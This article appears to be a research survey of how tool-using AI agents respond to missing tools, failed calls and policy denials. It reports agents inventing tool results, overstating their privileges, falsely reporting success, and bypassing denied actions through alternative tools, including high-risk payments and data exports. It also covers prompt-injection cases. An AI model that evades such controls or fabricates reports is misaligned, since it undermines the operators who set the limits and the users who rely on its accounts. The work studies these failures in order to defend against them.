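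A missing tool is not always a serious problem. In 261 of the tasks, the deleted tool did something a person could easily do instead, such as telling a joke. Claude noticed the tool was missing in only 54% of these tasks, but still completed 41% of them. In the other 314 tasks, it noticed 85% of the time and completed 9% of the tasks.

Noticing a gap did not reliably lead models to ask for help either. When models could ask a person questions, Claude still recognised 85% of the gaps in the harder tasks but asked for help in only 27%, and its success rate did not improve. An agent's ability to report a gap when asked seems to be separate from its ability to act on it.

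### Results that no tool returned

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested 19 more recent models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In 750 of them the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model is likely to remember. If the remembered value turns up in the answer, the model has not relied on the tool. The other 250 tasks need no tool. Soni sorts failures of tool use under four labels:

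- **Tool-Skip:** the model does not make the call it needs (11.8% to 28.5% of the tasks that need a tool, depending on the model).
- **Result-Ignore:** the model calls the tool but does not use the result (0.7% to 30.4%).
- **Output-Fabrication:** the model calls the tool and adds invented details to what it returned (0.13% to 2.42%).
- **Unnecessary-Tool-Use:** the model calls a tool when none is needed (under 2% for every model except two versions of Llama 3.1, which did so in 77.7% and 98.4% of the tasks that need no tool).

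Grok-4.3 had a fabrication rate of 0.13%, or about one reply in 750, compared with 0.67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.20% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 2.42% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These rates are encouraging, but the fabrication label applies only after the model has called a tool. If a model invents a value without calling one, the reply is labeled Tool-Skip. Soni saw this in two older models left out of the main ranking. They made no valid calls on the tasks that needed a tool, yet some of their answers cited a tool as the source.

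*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often agents reported something that only a tool could have provided when no tool had run. Across 13 mostly older models, the share of runs in which this happened ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3, which is built on Llama 3.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash did it in 38.5% of runs. These are minimum figures, because the automatic rule for detecting such reports missed about a third of the cases that a second model identified.

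The host was largely responsible. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and if there was a final answer, it ended the run without executing the call. The model had in effect guessed the call's result. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs with no executed call. Changing the interface can change this behaviour considerably. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs on this host and in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-call format.

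Agents can also invent a value after a real call returns nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that only a tool could answer and made sure the tool never supplied the answer. When the tool reported a timeout or server error, none of the replies were dishonest under the main prompt. When it reported success but withheld the value, the rate of dishonest replies depended on what it returned instead, and was highest, at 45.3%, for the placeholder "[REDACTED]". The paper's broad definition of dishonesty covers invented values, false excuses, and replies that pass on the placeholder as if it were the answer, though these last replies would probably deceive few people.

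This result matters for permissions because a system that hides a field from an unauthorised agent may return a normal-looking record with the value blanked out, which appears to be among the riskiest ways to refuse. A clear error does not always prevent invention either. In the study by Woo and colleagues, coding agents sometimes invented data after an explicit refusal. Their task required a file, whereas the question from Sethi and colleagues needed only a reply, which may explain why the results differ.

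### Privileges that nobody granted

A tool can exist but lack a power the user asks for. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues gave 16 models tools with very short descriptions. For instance, the description of a tool that runs code mentioned only the code to run, but the imagined server behind it would also accept a hidden setting that turned off the sandbox. The user then asked for something that needed the hidden setting. The researchers counted how often a model guessed a risky setting and how often its accompanying text claimed the privilege anyway.

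Models guessed a risky setting in 0.78% of 768 cases, but their text claimed or implied a privilege they had not been granted in 65.95%. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B made an ordinary call to run code and wrote that the code would execute outside the sandbox. A real server would have run it inside, so the agent would have gained no extra access, but the user would have been misinformed about where the code ran.

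The 65.95% figure is probably a poor guide to ordinary use. The standard prompt told models that if a task needed a capability the tool did not document, they should "try your best to accomplish it using the tool anyway". There was no working server, so models could not discover that they were wrong. The count came from a list of keywords followed by another model's judgement. It reached 100% for the code tool across all models and both prompts, which suggests that the method may sometimes have also counted replies that mentioned the privilege only to decline it.

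A stricter prompt instructed the models to use only documented settings and to tell the user if these were insufficient. Guessed settings fell from 0.93% to 0.60%, a difference of only a case or two, while claims of privilege rose slightly, from 64.6% to 67.3%. Most of the models' calls were already valid, so there was little for the new rule to correct.

### Which remedy stops which failure

Constrained generation, such as masking tool names, can prevent calls to unknown tools. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested ten models with prompts designed to provoke such calls. When the models wrote their calls as free text, they named 34 non-existent tools. When an interface steered generation towards the listed tools, they named three, and only two small models did so. A strict mask would have blocked those three too, so the interface evidently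 did not fully enforce the list.

Claude Opus 4.8 made no invalid calls through that interface, but it declined to make any call in 70% of the trials. In free text, 13% of its replies contained an invalid call. These calls used the wrong type of value, such as words where the tool needed a number, rather than invented tools.

A host can also check each call against its list of tools and the arguments they accept, and reject calls that do not match. Shan and colleagues extend such checks to files and packages. Their checker took about 1.5 milliseconds per call, and agents that received its warnings corrected at least 95% of the bad calls it was tested on.

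Neither method reliably prevents the misuse of a real tool. The request to recalibrate the vehicle's sensors was a valid call, but it would not reroute the vehicle. Iyer scripted calls with arguments meant for a different tool, and 15% of them passed the check because the two tools accepted the same kinds of value. Constrained generation can even encourage misuse if the host also requires a tool call, as in the masked move_file example. The host should therefore let the model say in plain text that no tool fits.

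Invented results need other remedies, because the agent can write them without making an invalid call. To address the problem Gurram found, the host should stop the model as soon as it has written a tool call and execute the call before letting the model continue. Checking the finished answer is difficult. Gurram tried a monitor that withheld answers containing a number no tool had returned, but list numbering and parts of dates often triggered it, and most of the answers it withheld were not wrong.

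To handle unusable results, Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. This reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. A general instruction to verify the result, which gave the model no failure status to declare, reduced them only to 6.5%. The researchers also suggest converting silent failures into explicit errors before the model sees them. Their results support this approach, but they did not test it.

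That status line shows only whether a value arrived. For an agent's claims about its privileges, it would make sense for the host to include in each result the permissions the call ran with, for example "executed inside the sandbox, without network access". The agent could then report its permissions accurately, and a user or an automatic check could compare that report with the result.

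## How agents tell a refusal from a technical fault

The host can distinguish a call it refused from one that ran and returned an error, but the model has to infer the difference from the tool result. Lian and colleagues tested how well models do this by giving them the same failed call, attributed sometimes to a denial and sometimes to a fault.

### What the host passes on

Lian and colleagues first read the source code of three hosts to see what a model receives after a denial. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a developer can attach a check that runs before a tool does and, according to OpenAI, can "reject the call with a message". The SDK gives the model that message as the tool's output, through the same code that delivers a tool error. If the tool comes from an MCP server, the SDK also drops the isError flag, so the model gets only the text.

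Gemini CLI reports a policy denial in the same "error" field as a failed execution. It records internally that the cause was a policy violation but does not pass this on to the model. Codex CLI lets developers attach a script, called a hook, that blocks certain tool calls. Codex reports a blocked call with the same type of error as its other tool failures.

The text can still state the reason. Gemini CLI's denials begin "Tool execution denied by policy", which is clear enough. But when the wording is vague, the model has no separate marker to distinguish a refusal from a technical fault.

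Other hosts and formats work similarly. In Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, the reason for a denial "becomes the tool error that the LLM sees", according to the company's *Hooks*. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a single optional error flag for tool results. The Model Context Protocol lists failed services, invalid inputs and business-logic errors as uses of its isError flag, but has no category for denials.

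In Claude Code, a developer can have a second model judge each tool call. If that model rejects a call, Anthropic says the agent's turn ends by default and the user sees the reason. The developer can instead return the reason to the agent as a tool error so that it can continue. Ending the turn prevents the agent from mistaking the denial for a fault, but it also stops any remaining permitted work.

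### The experiment

Lian and colleagues wrote 43 scenarios about files, email and calendars, payments, cloud access, software deployment, and customer and employee records. For example, one user wants a refund outside the refund window, and another wants to make an internal incident report public. In each scenario, the agent has four tools and its first call fails, but another tool could produce the same effect, such as sending the same file to the same recipient.

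The researchers varied the reason for the failure (a denial, a fault or no stated reason) and how much guidance the agent had afterwards. There were four levels of guidance:

1. The agent has no alternative tool.
2. It has an alternative tool, but nothing points to it.
3. It has an alternative tool, and the result of an unrelated tool contains a hint about it.
4. It has an alternative tool, and the message about the failed call contains the hint.

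The hint used the same wording, "If X is unavailable, Y...", whatever the reason for the failure. Combining three reasons with four levels of guidance gave 12 conditions. The plan was to run each model on every scenario five times in each condition, for 2,580 runs per model. Some runs were missing for one model, so the total across all models was 23,056.

Each denial carried the status "denied", named the host's policy as the source and stated the rule. Agents therefore did not have to guess the reason, and the experiment tests only whether they act on it.

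In the main version, the researchers also wrote the start of the conversation, up to and including the failed call and one unrelated call. The model could then take up to six steps. A script checked whether it called the alternative tool with arguments that would produce the effect. Because the tools were simulated, the call itself counted as the effect. Lian and colleagues call this a switch, and they class it as a recovery if it follows a fault and a workaround if it follows a denial.

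Every condition uses the same conversation, so only the reason and the hint can explain a difference between conditions. But in that conversation the agent has already kept working after a denial, which may encourage the model to continue.

All nine models were low-cost and came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot (which makes Kimi). Three ran with reasoning switched off, two of them because OpenAI's interface did not accept tools and reasoning together. The study included no models from Anthropic or Google, and more capable models may behave differently.

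### Measuring discrimination

To measure how well an agent separates the two cases, Lian and colleagues define discrimination as:

discrimination = switch rate after a fault − switch rate after a denial

For example, GPT-6-luna had 175 runs in each condition (35 everyday requests, five times each). When it had an alternative tool and no hint, it switched to that tool in 53% of runs after a fault and 19% after a denial. The difference, its discrimination, was 34 percentage points.

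An agent that always recovered from faults and always respected denials would score 100. An agent that always switches and one that always gives up both score 0, so the score means little without the rates at which an agent recovers from faults and works around denials. For example, Kimi-K2.6 and Kimi-K3 both scored 37 without a hint, but Kimi-K2.6 worked around 30% of denials and Kimi-K3 worked around 18%.

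### Results without a hint

This table shows how often each model switched when it had an alternative tool but no hint, on the 35 everyday requests.

| Model | After a fault | After a denial | Discrimination (points) | No reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 29% | 9 | 38% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 67% | 30% | 37 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 22% | 28 | 49% |
| GPT-5-nano | 65% | 15% | 50 | 74% |
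| GPT-6-luna | 53% | 19% | 34 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 17% | 3% | 14 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 21% | 4% | 17 | 30% |
| Kimi-K3 | 55% | 18% | 37 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 27% | 6% | 21 | 27% |

All nine models switched less often after a denial than after a fault, by 9 to 50 points. They evidently respond to the stated reason, even though the denial and the fault arrive in the same kind of message.

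The models were not especially good at respecting denials or recovering from faults, though. Some found the alternative tool by themselves and used it in up to 30% of runs after a denial. The best model recovered from only two thirds of faults. GPT-5.4-nano almost never worked around a denial, but it also rarely recovered from a fault, so it may have respected denials more because it gives up easily than because it understood them.

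When the message gave no reason, every model's switch rate was within 9 percentage points of its rate after a fault. GPT-5-nano switched in 74% of these runs, compared with 15% after an explicit denial. An administrator who blocks an action but shows the agent only an unexplained failure therefore loses most of the restraint that an explicit denial would have produced. The same probably applies to messages such as "read-only file system".

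### Results with one hint

Adding one sentence to the failure message changed the picture considerably.

| Model | Denial, no hint | Denial with hint | Fault with hint | Discrimination with hint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 100% | 99% | −1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30% | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22% | 86% | 99% | 14 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15% | 77% | 97% | 19 |
| GPT-6-luna | 19% | 75% | 94% | 19 |
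| GPT-5.4-nano | 3% | 72% | 95% | 23 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 4% | 46% | 84% | 38 |
| Kimi-K3 | 18% | 17% | 62% | 45 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 6% | 3% | 43% | 40 |

(Some discrimination scores differ by a point from the rounded rates.)

Seven of the nine models went from bypassing 3–30% of denials to bypassing 46–100%. The increase ranged from 42 to 71 percentage points and was far too large to be due to chance for all seven. In 94% of runs, GPT-4o-mini called the alternative tool as its first action after the denial.

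The hint lowered discrimination in five models and raised it in four. Lian and colleagues write that once an agent knows how to continue, "it no longer asks why the call failed", which is true of GPT-4o-mini but overstates the case for the others. With GPT-5.6-luna, for instance, the hint raised recoveries from 21% to 84% and workarounds from 4% to 46%, so discrimination, the difference between the two, rose from 17 to 38 points. The model still responded to the reason for the failure, but the hint made it switch more often after both faults and denials. Judged by discrimination alone, the hint improved this model, even though the model now got around nearly half of the denials.

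The effect persisted without the prepared conversation, in a second version where four of the models planned every call from the user's request onwards. The researchers counted only runs in which the agent met the denial before it had used the alternative tool. When the denial included the hint, GPT-4o-mini worked around it in 91% of runs (100% in the prepared version), GPT-6-luna in 77% (75%), GPT-5.4-nano in 55% (72%) and DeepSeek-Flash in 13% (3%). Individual rates differed by up to 17 points between versions, but the models that followed the hint in the prepared version still followed it. GPT-4o-mini also followed the hint with real software, in the customer-list test.

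### The two models that resisted

Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-Flash worked around denials no more often with the hint than without it. With the hint, they also recovered from the fewest faults, at 62% and 43%, compared with 84–99% for the other seven models. No model both rarely worked around denials and often recovered from faults.

This could mean that the two models ignore hints, and DeepSeek-Flash does tend to stop early. In 90% of runs where a denial came with a hint, it answered in words instead of calling another tool. But when the hint came in the result of an unrelated tool, Kimi-K3 used it after a fault and mostly disregarded it after a denial, as a good agent should. Its recovery rate rose from 55% to 79%, while its workaround rate rose only from 18% to 21%.

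There is no obvious pattern in which models resisted the hint. Kimi-K3 did far better than the older Kimi-K2.6, but GPT-6-luna, the newest of the six OpenAI models, did worse than GPT-5.6-luna. DeepSeek-Flash resisted the hint with its reasoning switched off, so reasoning is not always necessary. The study did not test the same model with reasoning on and off, so it does not show whether reasoning helps.

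### High stakes and improper requests

Ideally, agents would take more care when the forbidden action is dangerous. Lian and colleagues rated 24 scenarios as high-risk, 16 as medium-risk and three as low-risk. The high-risk scenarios included exporting all customer records, switching off a user's multi-factor authentication and paying $48,500 without the required second approver.

When the denial included the hint, the nine models together worked around 48% of denials in low-risk scenarios, 60% in medium-risk scenarios and 62% in high-risk ones. Four of the seven models that followed hints did so more often in high-risk scenarios than in medium-risk ones. The scenarios differ in other ways besides severity, and three low-risk cases are too few to support firm conclusions, but the results give no sign that higher stakes made the models more cautious. Even without a hint, the models worked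 around 20% of the high-risk denials.

Agents used workarounds least often in software deployment tasks (53%) and most often in tasks involving files, email and records (67–70%). The gap was much wider for GPT-5.4-nano, at 33% for deployment and 94% for files.

Eight of the 43 requests were improper in themselves, because the user either asked the agent to tamper with a control on the user's own conduct, such as by deleting their access log, or stated an improper purpose. The agent therefore had a second reason to stop, besides the denial. When the denial included the hint, the six OpenAI models still produced the forbidden effect in 40–80% of these runs, while Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-Flash did so in at most 15%.

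### How little a hint has to contain

The researchers also tried three wordings of the hint on four models, placing each one in an unrelated tool's result. The first was the ordinary "If X is unavailable" sentence. A stronger version added a recommendation to call the other tool, and a weaker one read only "Related tool: Y."

The recommendation changed the workaround rate by at most five percentage points. With the bare mention, GPT-6-luna worked around 76% of denials, compared with 83% with the ordinary sentence. GPT-4o-mini worked around denials in 59% of runs. An administrator therefore can't solve the problem by making the advice less pushy.

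### Why helpful error messages cause workarounds

Tool developers add such hints because current guidance recommends them. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises that error messages give "specific and actionable improvements" instead of opaque codes. Anthropic's page on handling tool calls suggests including what the model should try next, as in "Rate limit exceeded. Retry after 60 seconds." Arcade's *Recovery Guide*, a design pattern from a company that sells agent tools, applies to "any tool that can fail" and includes a list of alternative tools to try. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* explains a similar change to the standard as a way to let models correct their own mistakes and finish without human help.

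The hint is good advice for faults, where it raised GPT-5.4-nano's recovery rate from 17% to 95%. It does harm beside a denial. Whoever wrote it had a broken tool in mind, but the phrase "if move_file is unavailable" also fits a forbidden tool, which is in a sense unavailable.

When a denial message also describes another way to do the action, an agent might reasonably conclude that the administrator approves of that way. This is sometimes correct, as when a policy protects a password file and includes an instruction to edit the template instead. In the experiment, though, the suggested route always led to the forbidden effect, and the denial message included the rule.

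But implied permission can't be the whole explanation. The same seven models still bypassed 47–97% of denials when the hint came from an unrelated tool with no authority over the policy. The hint's wording, "Related tool: Y.", does not sound like permission either. A simpler explanation is that models often overlook the alternative tool until something draws attention to it. This fits their poor recovery from faults when they received no hint.

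The hint may also suggest that the goal is still achievable. Lian and colleagues favour this explanation because, in their test with real software, GPT-4o-mini got around the denial with a tool the hint had not named. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not separate them.

Hints inside the denial are probably a more pressing concern in practice than hints in another tool's result. In the 102 runs where GPT-6-luna planned its own calls and met a denial, it never called an unrelated tool afterwards, so it never received a hint from one.

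### Hints in published policies and tools

The researchers wrote all the experiment's hints themselves and made sure a suitable alternative tool existed. To find out whether real denials contain similar advice, they examined public policy files for Gemini CLI and a sample of blocking rules for hookify, a Claude Code plugin. They also looked at failure messages from the 99 most downloaded MCP servers on npm, a public library of software packages.

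| What they examined | Sample | With advice on what to do next | Pointing to another way to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI denial messages | 403 messages | At least 91 | At least 62 |
| Hookify blocking rules | 84 rules | 67 | 53 |
| MCP failure messages | 99 servers | At least 26 | 12 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the Gemini CLI and hookify rows cover denials, while the MCP row covers failures of any kind. Only three of the MCP servers had a refusal or access error that suggested another route. The count for MCP servers is probably too low, since the researchers could not see messages that servers generate while running. The hookify rules came from the first 300 results of a code search, so they may not be typical.

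Most of the advice was harmless, but some of it accompanied security rules. One policy blocked a command that deletes files and added "Use file manager instead". Another blocked two download commands to stop outbound traffic, then suggested a different way to fetch data if needed.

Such advice is risky because the rules tend to be narrow. Of 468 Gemini CLI rules that denied shell commands, 437 matched the beginning or pattern of a particular command, so a different command with the same effect could get through. OpenAI's *Hooks* similarly describes the Codex hook that blocks calls as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work with another tool.

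The survey found the elements of the experiment in real projects, but it does not show how often agents in those projects get around a denial. That also depends on the other rules and on any sandbox.

Arcade's guide tells developers to distinguish failures that a retry could fix from permanent ones. That distinction is not enough, because an agent has good reason to try another tool when one is permanently broken, but not when its action has been denied. Whoever writes a denial message has to consider whether following its advice would lead to the forbidden effect. Google's example message for Gemini CLI, "Deletion is permanent", explains the rule without offering a way around it. In the budget example, the message could state that drafts may not go into board-papers and suggest leaving a note for Finance.

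## Where a refusal appears and how much it explains

The host chooses a refusal's content and where it appears in the conversation. Woo and colleagues tested whether the position matters by giving 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same errors in different parts of the conversation.

### Five ways to deliver one error

A chat model reads a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as user, assistant or tool. An error normally arrives in a tool message. The researchers' software could also restate the error in a note, along with the tool's name and arguments. The note had the user role, although no person had written it.

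The software could add guidance too. After a temporary fault, the guidance was to repeat the call. After an error the agent could not repair, such as a missing permission, it said that neither retrying nor changing the arguments would help, and ended "Tell the user what happened." The researchers compared five forms:

| Form | Where the added text stands | Guidance | Failed call stays in the conversation | New user message after the failure |
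|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing added | No | Yes | No |
| C1 | In the tool message, after the error | Yes | Yes | No |
| C2 | In a note at the end of the user's earlier message | Yes | No | No |
| C3 | In a note in a new user message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C4 | In a note in a new user message | Yes | No | Yes |

Because the guidance reveals the right answer, scores for C1 to C4 measure whether a model acts on advice, not whether it can diagnose a failure by itself.

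### Models that did not stop

In the first experiment, eight models encountered errors in 60 invented scenarios on topics such as flights, parcels and library books. After an error they could not repair, seven of the eight stopped every time under C0, C1 and C2. Under C0, some may have stopped simply because they rarely called a tool again after any failure. Qwen3-8B never repeated a call after a temporary fault under C0 but always did under C2, where it still stopped after every error it could not repair.

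When the researchers removed the guidance from C2, Qwen2.5-7B stopped in only 30% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 60%. A prominent failure report seems to prompt another attempt unless it comes with advice to stop.

The eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, stopped in 2% of cases under C0, 10% under C1 and none under C2. It made another call in all 60 cases even when the researchers strengthened the wording by adding "Do not call any tool again". But it stopped in 59 of 60 cases when they kept the failed call and put a new user message after it.

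A second experiment compared all five forms on new scenarios. Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 98% of cases under C3 and in none under C2 or C4, so it evidently needed both the failed call and a new message after it. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases without any intervention (C0). Removing the failed call (C2) reduced this to 2%, while C3 raised it to 100%.

The Llama models apparently rely on the record of their own failed calls. Llama-3.1-8B also stopped in 58 of 60 cases when the conversation contained three failed calls and no new message. Woo and colleagues do not claim to know what happens inside the model.

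For most other models, the choice between C2 and C3 hardly mattered. Across all types of error, C3 beat C2 by 3.9 percentage points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones, but the difference disappears without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

The researchers also inserted errors, including policy denials, at 30 points in real coding sessions. Two models, one from each size group, took the right next step in 56% and 58% of cases under C3, 51% and 46% under C2, and about 21% and 23% under C0. The difference between C2 and C3 was statistically significant only for the larger model. These figures combine denials with other errors.

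A host therefore has good reason to leave a refused call in the conversation, as Ji recommends for failed actions generally. Keeping it has little downside, and removing it can make some models continue after the refusal. The experiments removed the call immediately after the failure, so they don't show what happens when a host shortens the conversation 50 steps later.

### Reporting a refusal to the user

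With the note, which was in form C3, Woo and colleagues' coding agent reported the refused access every time. Without it, a keyword search found a report in seven of 12 runs, but only three of those reports were sound. The researchers read all seven messages and found that one claimed the tests had passed, one only listed possible causes, and in two the agent reported the error but left an invented results file behind.

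The note and the guidance arrived together, so this test cannot show how much the position contributed. Another result suggests that accurate advice matters at least as much. The researchers' software had to infer the type of error from its wording, and it gave the right guidance for only 30% of the errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools. A program that was told what had failed did 17 to 19 points better, even though its advice stayed in the tool message. A host that has just denied a call also has the exact reason for the failure.

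C3 also has a security drawback because it copies the tool's error text into a message with the user's role, which models tend to treat as more authoritative. A malicious tool could hide instructions in its error text to give them that authority. For a denial, the host can avoid this by writing the whole message itself.

### What a reason adds

An agent that knows why a call was denied can look for a permitted way to help, meet a missing condition or ask the user to arrange access. If it sees only "denied", it cannot tell whether the problem can be fixed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the calls that a policy checker denied in simulated customer service. Of 153 denied calls in the retail tests, 29 concerned product availability, 27 a missing confirmation and 18 authentication. An agent can often fix these problems by looking something up or asking the customer.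 In the airline tests, 42 of 93 denied calls concerned bookings that did not qualify for cancellation, which the agent could not change by asking.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of explaining a refusal, using five Qwen models on similar tasks. In some runs, the agent was told only that its call had not run. In the others, it was also told which rule the call had broken and given a hint about the missing requirement, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. With the explanation, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that the agent later carried out after meeting the requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

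This kind of hint differs from the one in Lian and colleagues' experiments. Following "Ask the customer to confirm" makes the action permissible, whereas following "use copy_file instead" gets around the rule.

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, compared three levels of explanation under attack. In their example, a user wants to refund Bob, but an attacker has planted a note in the transaction list that asks for the money to go to Eve. The host denies the payment to Eve and can explain that the user never mentioned that recipient. The agent can then pay Bob. The researchers ran 70 such cases with one model, MiniMax-M2.7:

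| Message after a denial | User's task completed | Task completed in runs with a denial | Runs with a denial that had at least one more | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reason | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 0% |
| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 32.5% | 70.0% | 0% |
| None | 50.0% | 34.9% | 76.7% | 2.9% |

The explained denials did best on every measure, but the sample is small. The first column represents 42, 37 and 35 completed tasks, and the 2.9% represents two attacks.

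An instruction may work better than an explanation alone. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the pages that answered a question from a search index, so the right answer was "unknown", and varied what the search tool returned. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "unknown" in 16% of cases when the tool returned irrelevant pages as usual, 25% when it returned only a code for "no result", and 34% when it added an explanation. The rate rose to 70% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown".

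Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, answered "unknown" in under 8% of cases when given either the explanation or the instruction. They mostly answered from memory, sometimes correctly. An instruction in the system prompt raised the rate of "unknown" answers to about 17%. These models broke no rule, because a failed search doesn't forbid anything, but their results show that wording that works on small models may not work on large ones.

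### The argument for a generic failure

Guerin and Guerin (2026) argue in *KAIJU* that the agent should receive no reason for a refusal. An agent that reads why a call failed can rephrase the call, try another tool and gradually learn the policy's limits. The danger is greatest when text planted by an attacker is steering the agent, because each explanation then helps the attacker.

In Guerin and Guerin's system, a model plans a set of tool calls, and ordinary program code checks each one before it runs. If the code blocks a call, the model receives a generic error, so it "does not distinguish a blocked tool from a failed one". They support this design by citing Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 defences, each more than 90% of the time, by adapting their attacks to how the defences responded.

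A refusal can also disclose information. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out that a refusal to open a protected record can reveal that the record exists.

The concern is reasonable, but there is little evidence that hiding reasons helps. Guerin and Guerin measured their system's speed and completion on 40 queries, but did not test whether generic errors reduce probing. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on training, prompts or filters, while the KAIJU check is fixed code, which an attacker cannot get past by persuasion. A generic error also still shows the model that the call failed, so it can learn something about the policy from which calls succeed, though more slowly than if it had the reasons.

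Hiding the reason for a refusal also makes agents more likely to try another route, because they tend to treat an unexplained failure as a fault. The nine models that Lian and colleagues tested without a hint took another route in an average of 46% of runs after a failure with no reason, compared with 16% after an explained denial.

KAIJU's design makes this worse. When a call fails, a component called the micro-planner may retry with different arguments, switch to another tool or skip the step, but it can't ask the user. Since a denial looks like any other failure, the system can respond to it by searching for another route. The code checks each new attempt, so this is safe if the checks cover every route to the forbidden effect, in which case explaining the rule would also reveal little that an agent could exploit. If the checks miss a route, an agent may find it while trying to complete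 the task, without intending to break the rule.

### How much to disclose

The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of explanation. Guerin and Guerin's example of a harmful reason is a message that a command matched a particular text pattern. An attacker could use that detail about the check to write a command the pattern misses. "Policy forbids deleting files in this folder" is enough for the agent to comply and doesn't reveal how the check works.

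A host can therefore state the rule and keep the technical details in a log for the administrator. If a record's existence is secret, the host can return the same denial whether or not the record exists. This compromise seems sensible, but none of these studies tested it against an attacker who adapts to the responses. The case for saying less is stronger when an agent reads a lot of untrusted text and the checks have known gaps. Even then, the host can label the refusal as a denial and tell the agent to stop.

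### An annotated denial message

For the budget file, a denial could read:

> Company policy denied this call, so move_file did not run. Drafts may not go into board-papers, with any tool, until Finance has signed them off. Retrying or changing the arguments will not help. Tell the user about this refusal. You may leave a note for Finance. Reference: 4127.

| Wording | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
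| "Company policy denied this call." | Experimental | Lian and colleagues found far fewer workarounds after a labelled denial than after an unexplained failure. The label came with the rule, so their separate effects are unknown. |
| "move_file did not run." | Plausible | It removes doubt about whether the file has already moved. |
| "Drafts may not go into board-papers" | Experimental, but only alongside other elements | The denials of Lian and colleagues stated the rule, as did the explanations of Sankar and colleagues. |
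| "by any tool" | Weak | In a test by Lian and colleagues, removing a field that stated the scope raised workarounds only from 44% to 48%. |
| "until Finance has signed them off" | Experimental, with a modest effect | Agents met more of the missing requirements when Sankar and colleagues supplied the rule and a hint. |
| "Retrying or changing the arguments will not help. Tell the user about this refusal." | Experimental, from a small test | The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs when Woo and colleagues added similar guidance in a new message. |
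| "You may leave a note for Finance." | Plausible | It offers a useful next step that does not put the file in the folder. |
| "Reference: 4127." | Plausible | The administrator can look up the details without showing them to the agent. |

The message leaves out copy_file and any other tool that could put the budget in the folder, because a single hint of that kind led most models to bypass the denial. Nobody has tested the complete message, and a longer text could weaken the effect of its most important sentences. If a host has to shorten it, the label, the rule and the instruction to tell the user are the parts most worth keeping.

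## Repeating actions that have been blocked

A refusal stops one call, but the agent can make the same call again. In the budget example, an agent that reads "Denied by policy" might call move_file again with the same file and folder. The host refuses that call too, so the folder stays as it was. But each attempt takes time and costs money, and an agent that uses its whole run on refused calls may never finish the permitted work or tell the user about the refusal.

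### When trying again makes sense

Agents retry partly because retrying often works. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, then made a tool fail. Retrying cleared timeouts, network errors and locked databases half the time, and agents gave the right answer in 55–60% of runs with these faults. When the operating system refused access to a file, retrying never worked, and agents gave the right answer in 6.6% of runs.

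If the message doesn't reveal which kind of failure it is, each failed repeat is evidence that the obstacle will last. Let q be the chance that the failure is temporary, and s the chance that a repeat succeeds if it is. After n failed repeats, the chance that the failure is temporary is:

q(1 − s)ⁿ / (q(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − q)

If q and s are both one half, the probability that the block is temporary falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and then 1/9 as repeats fail. The chance that the next repeat works drops from 25% to 17%, 10% and then 6%. One or two repeats are therefore reasonable, but a tenth is not. When the message states that a policy forbids the call, q is zero, so even the first repeat is useless.

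A host can make the first few retries itself. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested this with coding agents, allowing up to three attempts with waits of one and two seconds between them. Every temporary failure that triggered retries cleared, while all 101 runs with a lasting failure used both extra attempts. The retries did not significantly change how many tasks the agents solved. In one condition, the agents had already been recovering in every run without host retries.

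A model that rarely retries wastes little effort on denied actions, but it also abandons work it could have finished. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where 15% of actions failed at random, Claude Sonnet 5 immediately retried 71.8% of the actions that timed out and GPT-OSS 20B retried none. Woo and colleagues found that, without guidance, five of six models repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases.

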